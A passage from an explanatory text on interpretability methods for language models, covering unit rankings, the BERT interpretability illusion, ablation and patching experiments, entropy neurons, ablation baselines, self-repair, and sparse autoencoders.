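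In GPT-2 small, the output of the last feed-forward layer varies in a similar way with the number of active consensus units. In the March preprint, Balogh found that the output's average length was 70 where all seven units were active and 126 where only two were. If unit 2 is active at two tokens, the layer's output may therefore be much longer at one than at the other.

Units that make up a large share of a layer's output can still have little effect on the model's predictions. At tokens where unit 2123 is strongly active, a group of five units accounts for 54% of the length of the layer's output, and another group of ten accounts for 23%. According to Balogh, removing the five raised perplexity by only 0.2%, while removing the ten raised it by 1.3%. The five mostly promote very common words such as "the" and "in", which the rest of the model already promotes.

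A rank also doesn't show how large an activation is or, in a gated model whose units are ranked by absolute value, whether it is positive or negative. Recording the activation and the layer's whole output beside each rank makes these differences visible.

### An illusion in BERT

The highest activations of a unit can misleadingly suggest a single clear meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show this for neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Using the same model, they found a different pattern in each of three datasets, and each looked convincing on its own. The neuron's top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

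(Their "neurons" are entries of the vector BERT computes at a special marker in front of each sentence. They are not feed-forward units, and BERT also reads text in both directions.)

To find out how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two people looked at each list of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had been picked at random or for their high activation. Both saw a pattern in:

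- 20 of 25 lists for single neurons
- 27 of 33 lists for random directions, which are random mixtures of all the neurons
- 4 of 29 lists of random sentences

Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Perhaps the most worrying result is that random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, even though nobody would expect a random mixture to stand for a single concept.

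Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three reasons. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the furthest point in any direction is a different kind of sentence in each. Nearby sentences in that space tend to have similar meanings, so the ten furthest in a direction often share a theme just because they are close together. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found an average of 0.56 per list and another found 1.6.

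They also looked for meanings that hold across collections. For each neuron, they sorted a collection into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only about 1.6% of the pairs changed in the same direction in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce. Some neurons therefore do have consistent associations, but testing on one collection makes such associations look much more common than they are.

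If a unit stays at the top for several prefixes and all of them come from Wikipedia, a pattern among them may reflect Wikipedia as much as the unit. An easy way to check is to collect the unit's highest activations separately from encyclopedia articles, fiction, conversation and code, and compare the lists.

### Reading a unit by ranges of activation

Different triggers may activate the same unit to different degrees. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a unit in an image model, unit 136, that responds mostly to snow at its highest activations and to dogs at lower ones. Someone who looked only at the top examples would call it a snow unit and miss the dogs. To find such cases, the paper divides the range from zero to the unit's maximum activation into eight equal parts and counts the kinds of image in each.

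Haider and colleagues apply the idea to language models, including Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they study entries of the hidden state between layers, not feed-forward units. They found that an entry's values for texts on one topic roughly form a bell curve, and the curves for different topics often have different centres. In Llama, entry 1525 took middling values on news about science and technology. Texts near the top of that range also tended to involve business, and those near the bottom involved sport or world affairs. In GPT-2, topics overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

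They first argue that such entries are usually polysemantic. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the top 30% of entries were the same for positive and negative film reviews. But an entry with a high baseline would also be in both sets, even if it responded to neither kind of review. Subtracting each entry's baseline first would have separated these cases.

Their method assigns a topic the range

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

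where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of an entry's values on texts about that topic. To test it, they tried to make Llama fail to recognize one news topic while leaving the others alone. They took the 30% of entries with the highest values for the topic in the second-to-last layer, and set them to zero either always or only when they fell inside the range.

| | Always set to zero | Set to zero only in the range |
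|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy on the chosen topic | 93 points | 94 points |
| Loss of accuracy on the other topics | 66 points | 48 points |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (7.0 before) | 12.8 | 8.0 |

Using the range clearly does less damage to the model overall, but the other topics still lost almost half of their accuracy, so the ranges are far from separate. This overlap is unsurprising for bell curves. If two topics have the same spread and their centres are one standard deviation apart, the range for one contains 93% of the values for the other. At two standard deviations it contains 69%, and at three, 31%.

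When you track prefixes, activation ranges are more useful for checking labels. If a unit ranks first at a prefix with an activation of 3, other texts where its activation is near 3 are a better guide to what it is responding to there than a label based on its highest activations.

### Units that pass strict tests

These problems don't affect all units equally. The token detectors in OPT passed strict tests on varied text, which a unit with several common, unrelated triggers could not have done. Gurnee and colleagues found that the universal units in GPT-2 and Pythia usually have a clear interpretation. But universal units are rare, and they take this as evidence that single units are the wrong level for explaining most of a model's behaviour.

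Units that predict a particular next word may also be less prone to the illusion found in BERT. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that such units should behave consistently whatever the subject, because their role is to predict that word. As evidence, it notes that each unit's top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Two sources are limited evidence, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

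Feed-forward units are also more likely than the entries in the BERT study to match individual features, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with single units during training. No such step acts on the entries of a layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many entries of the feed-forward layers' output as feed-forward units to account for the choice between singular and plural verbs.

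Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test on the sets of about 200 units that preserved the preference for the correct verb form. When they held only those units at their averages, on sentences they hadn't used to choose them, the preference almost disappeared. The sentences followed four simple templates, though, and both tests applied to each set as a whole. Neither test would reveal whether a unit in the verb agreement set also responded to something unrelated, such as baseball scores.

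## Changing a unit to see whether it matters

A unit can rank first at a prefix and make no difference to the next word, while a unit far down the list decides it. Take two invented units at a prefix where the model is about to output either " a" or " an" (each token includes the space in front):

| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 8 | 0.5 |
| Added to the score of " a" per point | 0.5 | 0 |
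| Added to the score of " an" per point | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total added to " a" | 4 | 0 |
| Total added to " an" | 4 | 1 |

J raises the scores of both articles equally, so it makes them more likely relative to other words but not relative to each other. K raises the score of " an" by 1 relative to " a". The softmax turns a difference in scores into a ratio of probabilities, so K multiplies the odds of " an" against " a" by e, or about 2.7. If the two are tied without K, K raises " an" from 50% to 73% of their combined probability. If " a" is ahead by 6 without K, K raises " an" only from 0.2% to 0.7%.

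A unit can also matter when it is inactive. If a unit is normally near 6 but falls to 0 at one prefix, it ranks at the bottom by absolute value there, even though the fall may be what changes the prediction.

### Ablation and patching at one prefix

The direct test is to change the activation and let the model recompute everything that comes after it. A convenient measure is

D = score of " an" − score of " a"

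where the scores are those the model computes before the softmax. Ablation at one prefix takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the prefix and record D.
2. Run it again, overwriting the unit's activation at the last token with a fixed value, such as zero or the unit's average.
3. Record the new D and the two scores behind it. D falls in the same way whether " an" has lost or " a" has gained.
4. Do the same to 100 other units of the same layer, picked at random from those with similar activations.
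5. Repeat the comparison on other texts.

Without step 4, a drop in D is hard to interpret, because overwriting any highly active unit disturbs the model somewhat. If the unit's effect is larger than those of all 100 controls, chance alone would produce that result about 1% of the time. No other unit ranks as high as the top one, so its controls have to come from just below it in the ranking. Matching them on the length of the vector that the ablation removes is better still, because the comparison then shows whether the vector's direction matters and not only its length.

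Patching needs two prompts with the same number of tokens that lead to different predictions. The researcher stores the unit's activation on the first prompt, writes it into a run on the second, and computes

recovered share = (D patched − D second) / (D first − D second)

If D is 2 on the first prompt, −2 on the second and 0 after patching, the unit has recovered 50% of the difference.

Ablation and patching can disagree. If either of two units is enough to produce the prediction, ablating one changes nothing, but patching one into the second prompt may restore the whole prediction. If the prediction depends on both units, ablating either destroys it, but patching only one restores nothing. Overwriting a unit only at the last token also leaves its contributions at earlier tokens unchanged, and attention may already have carried those forward.

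### The " an" unit in GPT-2 Large

Unit 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, is a clear example of what patching can establish. According to *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Miller and Neo isolated it in 2023. They wanted to know how a model that outputs one token at a time selects " a" or " an" before it has produced the word that determines which is correct.

Finding a prompt that made GPT-2 predict " an" was surprisingly hard, because the model rarely does so. The prompt that worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...", after which the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence, it tended towards other continuations, such as "picked up". Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made " a" the top prediction.

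Miller and Neo patched activations from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. Patching feed-forward layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference in D. They then patched that layer's units one by one, and patching unit 892 alone recovered 50%. The layer's thousands of other units together contributed nothing useful on this pair of prompts.

Both prompts end in "picked", so a unit that responded only to the word just read would have had the same activation in both, and patching it would have changed nothing. The result therefore rules out "picked" as the explanation, but the unit could still be responding to apples. To test this, Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text and sorted the positions by the unit's activation. The higher the activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was.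 The unit's output vector also matches the vector for " an" far better than it matches those for nearly all other tokens. Together, these results show that the unit's activation tracks the upcoming word.

In the large check, the model made " an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times, although the word occurred 12,000 times, and the rise with activation was somewhat noisy. Other units also have output vectors close to " an", so the model may sometimes predict the word without unit 892. A similar unit for " though", number 1921 in layer 28, gave much messier results because it also promotes " however". Counting only " though" as a success marked many of its correct activations as errors.

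None of this explains how the model gets from "apple" to a high activation in unit 892. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied that question in Qwen3 models, using learned features rather than single units. Their prompts included "Someone who handles financial records is", which should lead to "an accountant". They found that features representing "accountant" are already active at "is". When the correct article was "an", setting such features to zero made it less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", the models' default.

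As a control, Hanna and Ameisen zeroed and boosted other active features picked at random. Zeroing them occasionally did harm too, but boosting them never helped. When they boosted the features for the planned word while freezing all the others, most of the benefit disappeared. So the planned word acts largely through intermediate features that promote the article, a role similar to that of unit 892. Only the model with 14 billion parameters reliably chose "an" where it was correct, while those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion always chose "a".

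### Different contexts, the same unit

Unit 892 is an example of a next-token unit, one whose output vector closely matches the vector of a particular token. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* investigated which attention heads activate such units. It scored each unit by

s = the largest value of (output vector · token vector) over all tokens

and kept the 40 highest-scoring units in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. For each unit, it collected the 20 prompts with the highest activation out of 10,000. It then took the dot product of each head's output with the unit's input weights and counted a head as active if the result was more than two standard deviations above the average head's.

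Different attention heads can raise the same unit in different contexts. Unit 364 in layer 31 promotes "number". One head raises it in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another in phrases about identification, such as "mobile number". The unit can therefore be among the most active at both "peaked at" and "mobile", which share neither a last word nor a subject. It has the same effect on the output in both contexts, although an observer might take it for a polysemantic unit because different heads raise it.

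It is less certain how common such specialized heads are. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* had GPT-4 describe when each head is active, then use the description to predict whether the head would be active on new prompts. Guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.575 for next-token units in GPT-2 Large and 0.558 for late-layer units picked at random. The distributions differ significantly, but the averages are only 0.017 apart. The "number" heads are convincing individual cases, but they don't show that most heads work this way.

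Switching off a head lowered the probability of the unit's token more on prompts where the head counted as active than on other prompts. The drops were small, though, and the study suggests this is because other heads respond to the same context or because backup heads take over when the first is switched off.

### Units that change the model's confidence

Entropy neurons are last-layer units with long output vectors that promote no particular word. They are named after entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

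Before the model computes its scores, it rescales the stream to a standard size. Suppose a unit adds a vector in a direction that the final matrix almost ignores. The vector adds nothing directly to any word's score, but it lengthens the stream, so the rescaling shrinks everything else. If the stream has length 100 and the unit adds a vector of length 75 at right angles to it, the new length is 125, and every score shrinks to 0.8 of its value:

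| | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the unit | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Probability | 88% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Score with the unit | 8 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Probability | 82% | 17% | 1.5% |

The order stays the same, but the model is less confident.

In GPT-2 small, the final matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, and about a dozen directions out of the 768 have almost no influence on them. Stolfo and colleagues found six units in the last layer that write almost entirely into those directions. To test whether these units act through the rescaling step before the final matrix, they replaced each unit's activation with its average and measured the change in prediction error twice, once normally and once with the rescaling held at its original strength. For 100 units picked at random, the two results were about the same. For the six, holding the rescaling fixed removed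 much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

A list of the words such a unit promotes is therefore misleading, because some words always rank highest even though the unit hardly promotes them. One of the six is unit 2123, Balogh's exception indicator. Removing it has a small effect, which would fit a role in regulating confidence.

The clearest example is unit 2378. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. During the repeat, the model can copy from the first pass and becomes very confident. When they stopped the unit from rising above its first-pass average, the entropy of the model's predictions during the repeat fell by up to 70%. The unit normally lowers the model's confidence, which increases the loss slightly when the prediction is right and reduces it a lot when the model is confidently wrong.

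A unit's output weights can even be misleading about its effect. Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of words. In Pythia 410M, unit 417 of layer 23 moves predictions towards those frequencies, yet its output vector suppresses common words. This happens because the model otherwise predicts common words more often than they occur.

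Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models up to Llama 2 7B (2023). Two later papers support and limit the account:

- *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to work without the rescaling. By comparing the effect of ablating three of these units in the different versions of GPT-2 Medium, it confirmed that they act through the rescaling.
- *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons in models before and after instruction training, so they can't explain why the two differ in confidence.

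These units also affect D. In the table, the difference between the first two words shrinks from 2 to 1.6, which could look like an effect on one of the words. If the differences between many pairs of words all change by the same factor, the unit is acting on confidence.

### What to put in the unit's place

Most units have no natural "off" value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since nothing in training makes it a neutral state. Take unit A from the earlier example, with an activation of 6.0, a baseline (its average activation) of 5.8 and an output vector of length 0.5. Setting the activation to zero removes a vector of length 3.0 from the stream, which measures what happens when the model loses something it has on every text. Setting it to the baseline removes a vector of length 0.1, the part of the unit's output that is particular to this prefix.

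Researchers use at least five replacement values:

| Replacement | Value | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | may be far from the unit's usual values |
| Average | mean over a reference text | may be a value the unit rarely takes |
| Resampled | the unit's activation on another input | the result varies with the input drawn |
| Peak | the unit's most common value | may ignore a second common value |
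| Optimal | the constant that keeps prediction error lowest | has to be learned for each task |

A unit that is at 0 on 90% of tokens and at 10 on the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes, and its most common value is 0. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares the optimal constant with several other replacement values. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds the optimal constant by starting from the average and adjusting it in small steps.

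Setting a unit to zero tends to do more damage than setting it to its average. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that later layers read from a shared stream, so removing even an irrelevant part can give them inputs unlike any they normally receive. In the paper's experiments, using zeros meant keeping more of the model to preserve its performance on a task.

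Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared four of the replacements directly. They studied entries of the attention heads' outputs, not feed-forward units. This table shows how often the model's top prediction was correct after they replaced a random half of these entries:

| | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 55.1% | 60.1% |
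| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Average | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resampled, three versions | 26.0% to 29.9% | 17.9% to 27.0% |

The first three methods perform similarly, and their ranking isn't stable. In RoBERTa, a bidirectional model, zero did best and peak worst of the three when 90% of the entries were replaced. Resampling did so badly partly because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text rather than from a closely matched prompt.

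The ranking may not carry over to feed-forward units. Most attention entries have values spread evenly around zero, so zero, the average and the peak of the distribution nearly coincide. A rectifier unit has its peak at zero and its average above zero, while an always-active unit has both far from zero. Changing half of a model's attention entries is also a different test from changing one unit to see its effect on one prediction.

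The choice can matter a lot for a single unit in newer models too. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four instruction-trained models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two feed-forward units accounted for more than half of the verdict. In Llama, replacing the activation of unit 11065 in layer 18 with its value from the opposite statement reduced the combined score differences from 7.78 to 3.67.

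They then expressed every replacement as a dose:

dose = 2(m − v) / (b − a)

The dose of a replacement is (v − m)/(a − m), where a is the unit's activation on the statement, b is its activation on the opposite statement, m is the midpoint between a and b, and v is the replacement value. A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the distinction between true and false, and −1 swaps it. Setting the activation to zero may therefore fail to remove the distinction. For example, if the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which is more than a full swap. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false.

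The average isn't always safe either. If the activations are 2.1 and 1.9 and the overall average is 1.5, the dose on the first statement is −5. Resampling from a balanced set of statements gives a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on which kind of statement is drawn. For a pair of matched prompts, the midpoint is therefore the cleanest way to remove the difference between them. Without such a pair, reporting results for both zero and the average at least shows whether a conclusion depends on which of the two is used.

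### Compensation by later layers

When one part of a model is ablated, later parts often change what they do and restore some of the lost effect, which researchers call self-repair. A small change in D is therefore weak evidence that a unit is unimportant.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this repair is only apparent. Suppose one unit adds 5 to D and a later unit responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the first unit removes its 5 and also the −2 that was a response to it, so D falls by 3 instead of 5. The model appears to have repaired part of the damage, but the later unit has followed the same rule throughout.

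To find out whether real units behave this way, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose and measured the contribution of later units and other small components:

contribution = own part + slope × dose

A component with a negative slope works against the signal, and the paper calls it a counterweight. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Each component's line, fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, predicted its contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well. A component that switched on only after damage would not have produced a straight line.

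The components came from a search for output weights that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about other units. The search again showed that such weights can be misleading. Unit 8972 in layer 23 of Llama suppresses "lie", "lies" and "lying", but in the intact model it works slightly against the correct verdict on both true and false statements. The study covers a single task and can't rule out backups that are inactive until something else fails.

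Attention heads show signs of both. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia-410M, one by one. Heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it, as counterweights would, while the combined contribution of a set of backup heads increased. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce that increase, so the backup response must depend on an indirect route.

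In many newer models, layers also oppose each other during ordinary processing. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's addition tends to point partly against the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both additions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When they changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

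They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2. A GPT-2 unit's output vector may therefore be a better guide to its lasting effect than a Llama unit's, so results like those for unit 892 may not transfer between models. Measuring D at the end of the model accounts for the corrections, which are missed when the effect is read off the output vector.

To find a real backup, a researcher has to remove two things. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks components by

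growth = effect of ablating Y when X is already gone − effect of ablating Y alone

If ablating Y lowers D by 0.1 in the intact model but by 1.5 after X has been ablated, Y is probably a backup for X. The paper shows that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method recovered the known backup heads in a well-studied GPT-2 task. The paper also reports tests on eight models from other families. If ablating a top-ranked unit seems to do nothing, the obvious candidates for its backup are units with similar output vectors in the same layer and the next few layers.

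## Tracking groups of units or learned features instead

Interchangeable units also make rankings misleading. One may replace another in the top-k set between "The river" and "The river bank", even though the layer is still doing the same thing. A polysemantic unit causes the opposite mistake by staying at the top while the subject changes. Some properties are also spread across several units. In Llama-3.1-8B, nine units together detect the plural *-s*, and any of them may rank too low to notice.

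In these cases it makes more sense to follow a weighted sum of many units. If the property of interest is known in advance, a classifier trained on labelled text can supply the weights. *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) trained linear classifiers on the 3,072 feed-forward units in each layer of BERT to predict each token's part of speech, and they were right for 85% to 95% of tokens. Some of this accuracy is memorization, since a classifier trained on randomly assigned labels still reached 72.4% in layer 5, compared with 94.6% for the real labels.

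Without a property in mind, a researcher can look for patterns in the activations themselves, either within one text or across very many.

### Factoring the table into groups

Ecco looks for patterns within one text using non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates the table of prefixes and units by a few groups:

a(t, u) ≈ Σ h(t, g) × w(g, u)

Here a(t, u) is the activation of unit u at token t, h(t, g) is the strength of group g at that token, w(g, u) is the unit's weight in the group, and the sum runs over the groups. Strengths and weights cannot be negative. The computer starts from random values and adjusts h and w until the squared error stops falling.

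Take four invented units at four tokens of "The river bank is steep", leaving out the untypical first token:

| | P | Q | R | S | Strength of group 1 | Strength of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| bank | 6 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| is | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| steep | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Weight in group 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Weight in group 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | | |

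Two groups reproduce the table exactly. For example, Q's activation at "bank" is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5. Group 1 stays level from "river" to "bank" while group 2 briefly rises. This suggests a simpler interpretation than the ranking of individual units, where the top unit changes from P to R at "bank" and back to P at "is", which looks like an interruption.

However, the same table has other exact factorizations. Group 1 could have strengths of 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 if P, Q and S had weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 in group 2. Group 1 would then drop sharply at "bank" instead of staying level. The activations alone don't determine which version is right, and the one the computer finds may depend on the random starting values. An easy precaution is to repeat the factorization from several starts and keep only the groups that appear every time. The researcher also has to choose the number of groups.

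A layer of 3,072 units over 500 tokens has about 1.5 million activations, while a summary with ten groups needs only about 36,000 numbers. In Alammar's main example, ten groups summarize the first layer's activations on a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. One group is strongest on pronouns. Others are strongest at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which Alammar attributes to units that respond to position. But these groups could also reflect vocabulary or subject, which differ between parts of a passage. Rearranging the paragraphs would distinguish these explanations, because a group that tracks position would stay strongest at the same place in the text, while one that tracks vocabulary or subject would move with its paragraph.

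A group shows only that some units rose and fell together in one text. Units for rivers and units for prices might form one group in a guide to fishing permits but separate groups in a novel. A group for a particular subject can't appear in a text that never mentions that subject. To check whether groups carry over to a second text, a researcher can keep the weights from the first text, fit only the strengths on the second, and compare the error with that of groups fitted to the second text from scratch. Alammar recommends using such pictures to form hypotheses that further tests could disprove.

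Gated units need an extra step because their activations can be strongly negative. Each unit gets two columns, one for its positive values and one for the size of its negative values. Arora and colleagues also mention a 2025 variant, semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, which accepts negative activations directly.

### Learning features from many texts

A sparse autoencoder learns its groups from a large body of text, often a billion tokens, and then applies them unchanged to any new text. It is a small network that takes the model's vector x at one position, such as the residual stream, and tries to reproduce it from a few active features:

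f = max(0, x · e + b)

x̂ = c + Σ f × d

Each feature has its own input weights e, threshold b and output vector d, and x̂ is the reconstruction, with a constant vector c added. Training reduces

squared length of (x − x̂) + λ × Σ f

where λ sets the price of activity. As *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) explains, there can be more features than entries in x, but only a few may be active at once. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the strongest features.

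Units G and H from the earlier example show why sparsity helps. Their activations were (4, 0) on rivers, (4, 3) on chess and (0, 4) on tax. An autoencoder could have three features with output vectors of length 1: (1, 0) for rivers, (0.8, 0.6) for chess and (0, 1) for tax. It can reproduce the chess activations with the chess feature at 5, or with rivers at 4 and tax at 3. The sparsity penalty is 5λ for the first and 7λ for the second, so training favours the single correct feature. For the text about both rivers and tax, at (4, 4), the penalty is 8λ for the correct pair of features but only 6λ for chess at 5 plus tax at 1. The autoencoder can separate subjects that share a unit, but it may misidentify them when two occur together, because different pairs of features can produce the same activations.

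Reading a feature's time course takes one pass of the model over the text. A standard autoencoder then processes each position's vector separately, which gives a table with a column for each feature, and the values still depend only on the prefix. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) found that, in tests on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from 2024, three types of autoencoder captured about 75% of the variance in the model's vectors. The remaining variance doesn't show up in any feature's time course.

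### Features that are active on many tokens

The problem of always-active units remains with learned features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a dense feature as one that is active on more than 10% of tokens. Its counts imply that about 105 of some 16,000 features in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B are dense. On average, at least ten of these are therefore active on each token, enough to fill a top-ten list if their activations are strong.

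Dense features reflect structure in the model's vectors, not just a flaw in the autoencoder's training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions these features represent from the vectors and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, it learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features didn't have this effect.

Most features that are active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner with nearly opposite weights. A feature's activation can't be negative, so representing a quantity that takes both signs requires two features. If one partner replaces the other at the top of the list, that quantity has changed sign. Subtracting one partner's activation from the other's gives a single time course for the pair.

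Some dense features track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Some in the last layer promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter, and one pair tracks how uncertain the model is. Others, in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches of text and seem to stand for different ideas in different texts. For example, the pair of features 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

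Sun and colleagues tested this by strengthening one partner or the other while the model continued a text. They then had a language model judge which partner's active passages the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that responded best, 2% to 5% of cases were rated unclear when the comparison passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A label based on many texts would therefore be misleading for these features. The researchers can't rule out that each pair has one general meaning that is hard to put into words. They also explain fewer than half of all dense features.

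Ranking by distance from baseline pushes dense features down the list, as it does for units. A feature that is active on 30% of tokens, always at the same strength, scores only about 1.5 when active. But this also pushes down features that track the ideas of a text, so dense features are worth ranking separately.

### Building in the order of tokens

Ordinary autoencoders learn from each token separately. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this favours features for local details, such as "The" at the start of a sentence, over features for what a passage is about. Their temporal autoencoder sets aside 20% of its features as "high-level". These must reconstruct the vector as well as they can by themselves, and the other 80% fill in what is missing. An extra term in training rewards high-level features for being similar at neighbouring tokens:

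−log [ e^s(own neighbour) / Σ e^s(neighbour in each text) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between the high-level features at a token and those at a preceding token, and the sum runs over all the texts in a training batch. The denominator stops the autoencoder from making its high-level features the same everywhere, because a token would then be no more similar to its own neighbour than to tokens in other texts.

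To measure smoothness, they took each active feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to how much the model's own vector changed. Lower values mean smoother features. The comparison is with a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has the same split but no reward for similarity:

| Gemma 2 2B | All features | High-level | Low-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
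| Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The temporal features are barely smoother overall. The main difference is that the smooth ones are now in the high-level part, which still helps anyone who wants to follow a subject without the details of each word.

Bhalla and colleagues then joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The eight most active temporal features switched on and off near the joins and were fairly steady in between. Some stayed active in a later, unrelated part, perhaps because the model retained earlier context. The steadiness is weak evidence about the model, because the features were trained to be steady. The changes at the joins are more informative, since a feature could be steady without changing there.

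Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that the usual training objective amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at the next, and that a text needs about as many features at its end as at its beginning. Neither assumption fits the models they measured. The vectors varied in more dimensions later in a text, and the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the vector at the next one. (In a stream of 2,304 entries, as in Gemma 2 2B, 500 unrelated vectors would account for about 22%.)

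Their alternative splits the vector at each token into two parts. An attention step estimates the predictable part from the features of earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the rest, the novel part. Like a unit with a high baseline, the predictable part is large but accounts for little of the change. In Gemma 2 2B, it makes up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by length but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explains 64% to 66%.

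In 50 stories written by GPT-5 with clear boundaries between events, the predictable part was much more similar at two tokens from the same event than at two from different events. Ordinary features showed little similarity even within an event. Here too, some of the smoothness comes from the method, because neighbouring tokens draw on almost the same earlier tokens, so the match with event boundaries is better evidence than the smoothness.

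Lubana and colleagues also claim that the predictable part correctly parses sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. But the causal mask prevents the model from using later words, so the predictable part at "man" is the same in "The old man sat down" and can't show which reading is right. At most, it can represent both readings as possible, as the researchers note when they explain their similarity test.

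The method has had little tuning and worked best in middle layers. In a deeper layer of a Llama model, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary autoencoders may suit such layers better, because the model may discard context there that it doesn't need to predict the next token.

### The case for single units

Arora and colleagues question whether learned features are needed at all for explaining a particular behaviour. Earlier comparisons often set features against the entries of a feed-forward layer's output, which is a much weaker basis than the units' activations. To compare units and features fairly, they ranked both by

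score = (a − a*) × slope

where a is the activation on one sentence, a* is its activation on a matching sentence with the opposite verb form, and the slope comes from RelP's linearized version of the model.

In a gated unit, RelP holds part of the gate fixed, but the unit still multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If these are 2x and 3x, their product is 6x². At x = 1 the product is 6 but its slope is 12, so multiplying the input by the slope would give 12, twice the correct contribution. RelP therefore halves the slope. With this correction, the scores in each layer add up to the same total.

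The main test was the verb-agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 sentence pairs per template for choosing units or features and 40 for testing them. The measure was

faithfulness = (D kept − D none) / (D full − D none)

where D is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. "Kept" means that everything outside the chosen set is at its average, "none" means that everything is at its average, and "full" is the intact model. With integrated gradients, units still needed somewhat larger sets than features did. With RelP, which produced the sets of about 200 units described earlier, the gap closed. The features even had some help, because the set could include the part of the vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B gave similar results.

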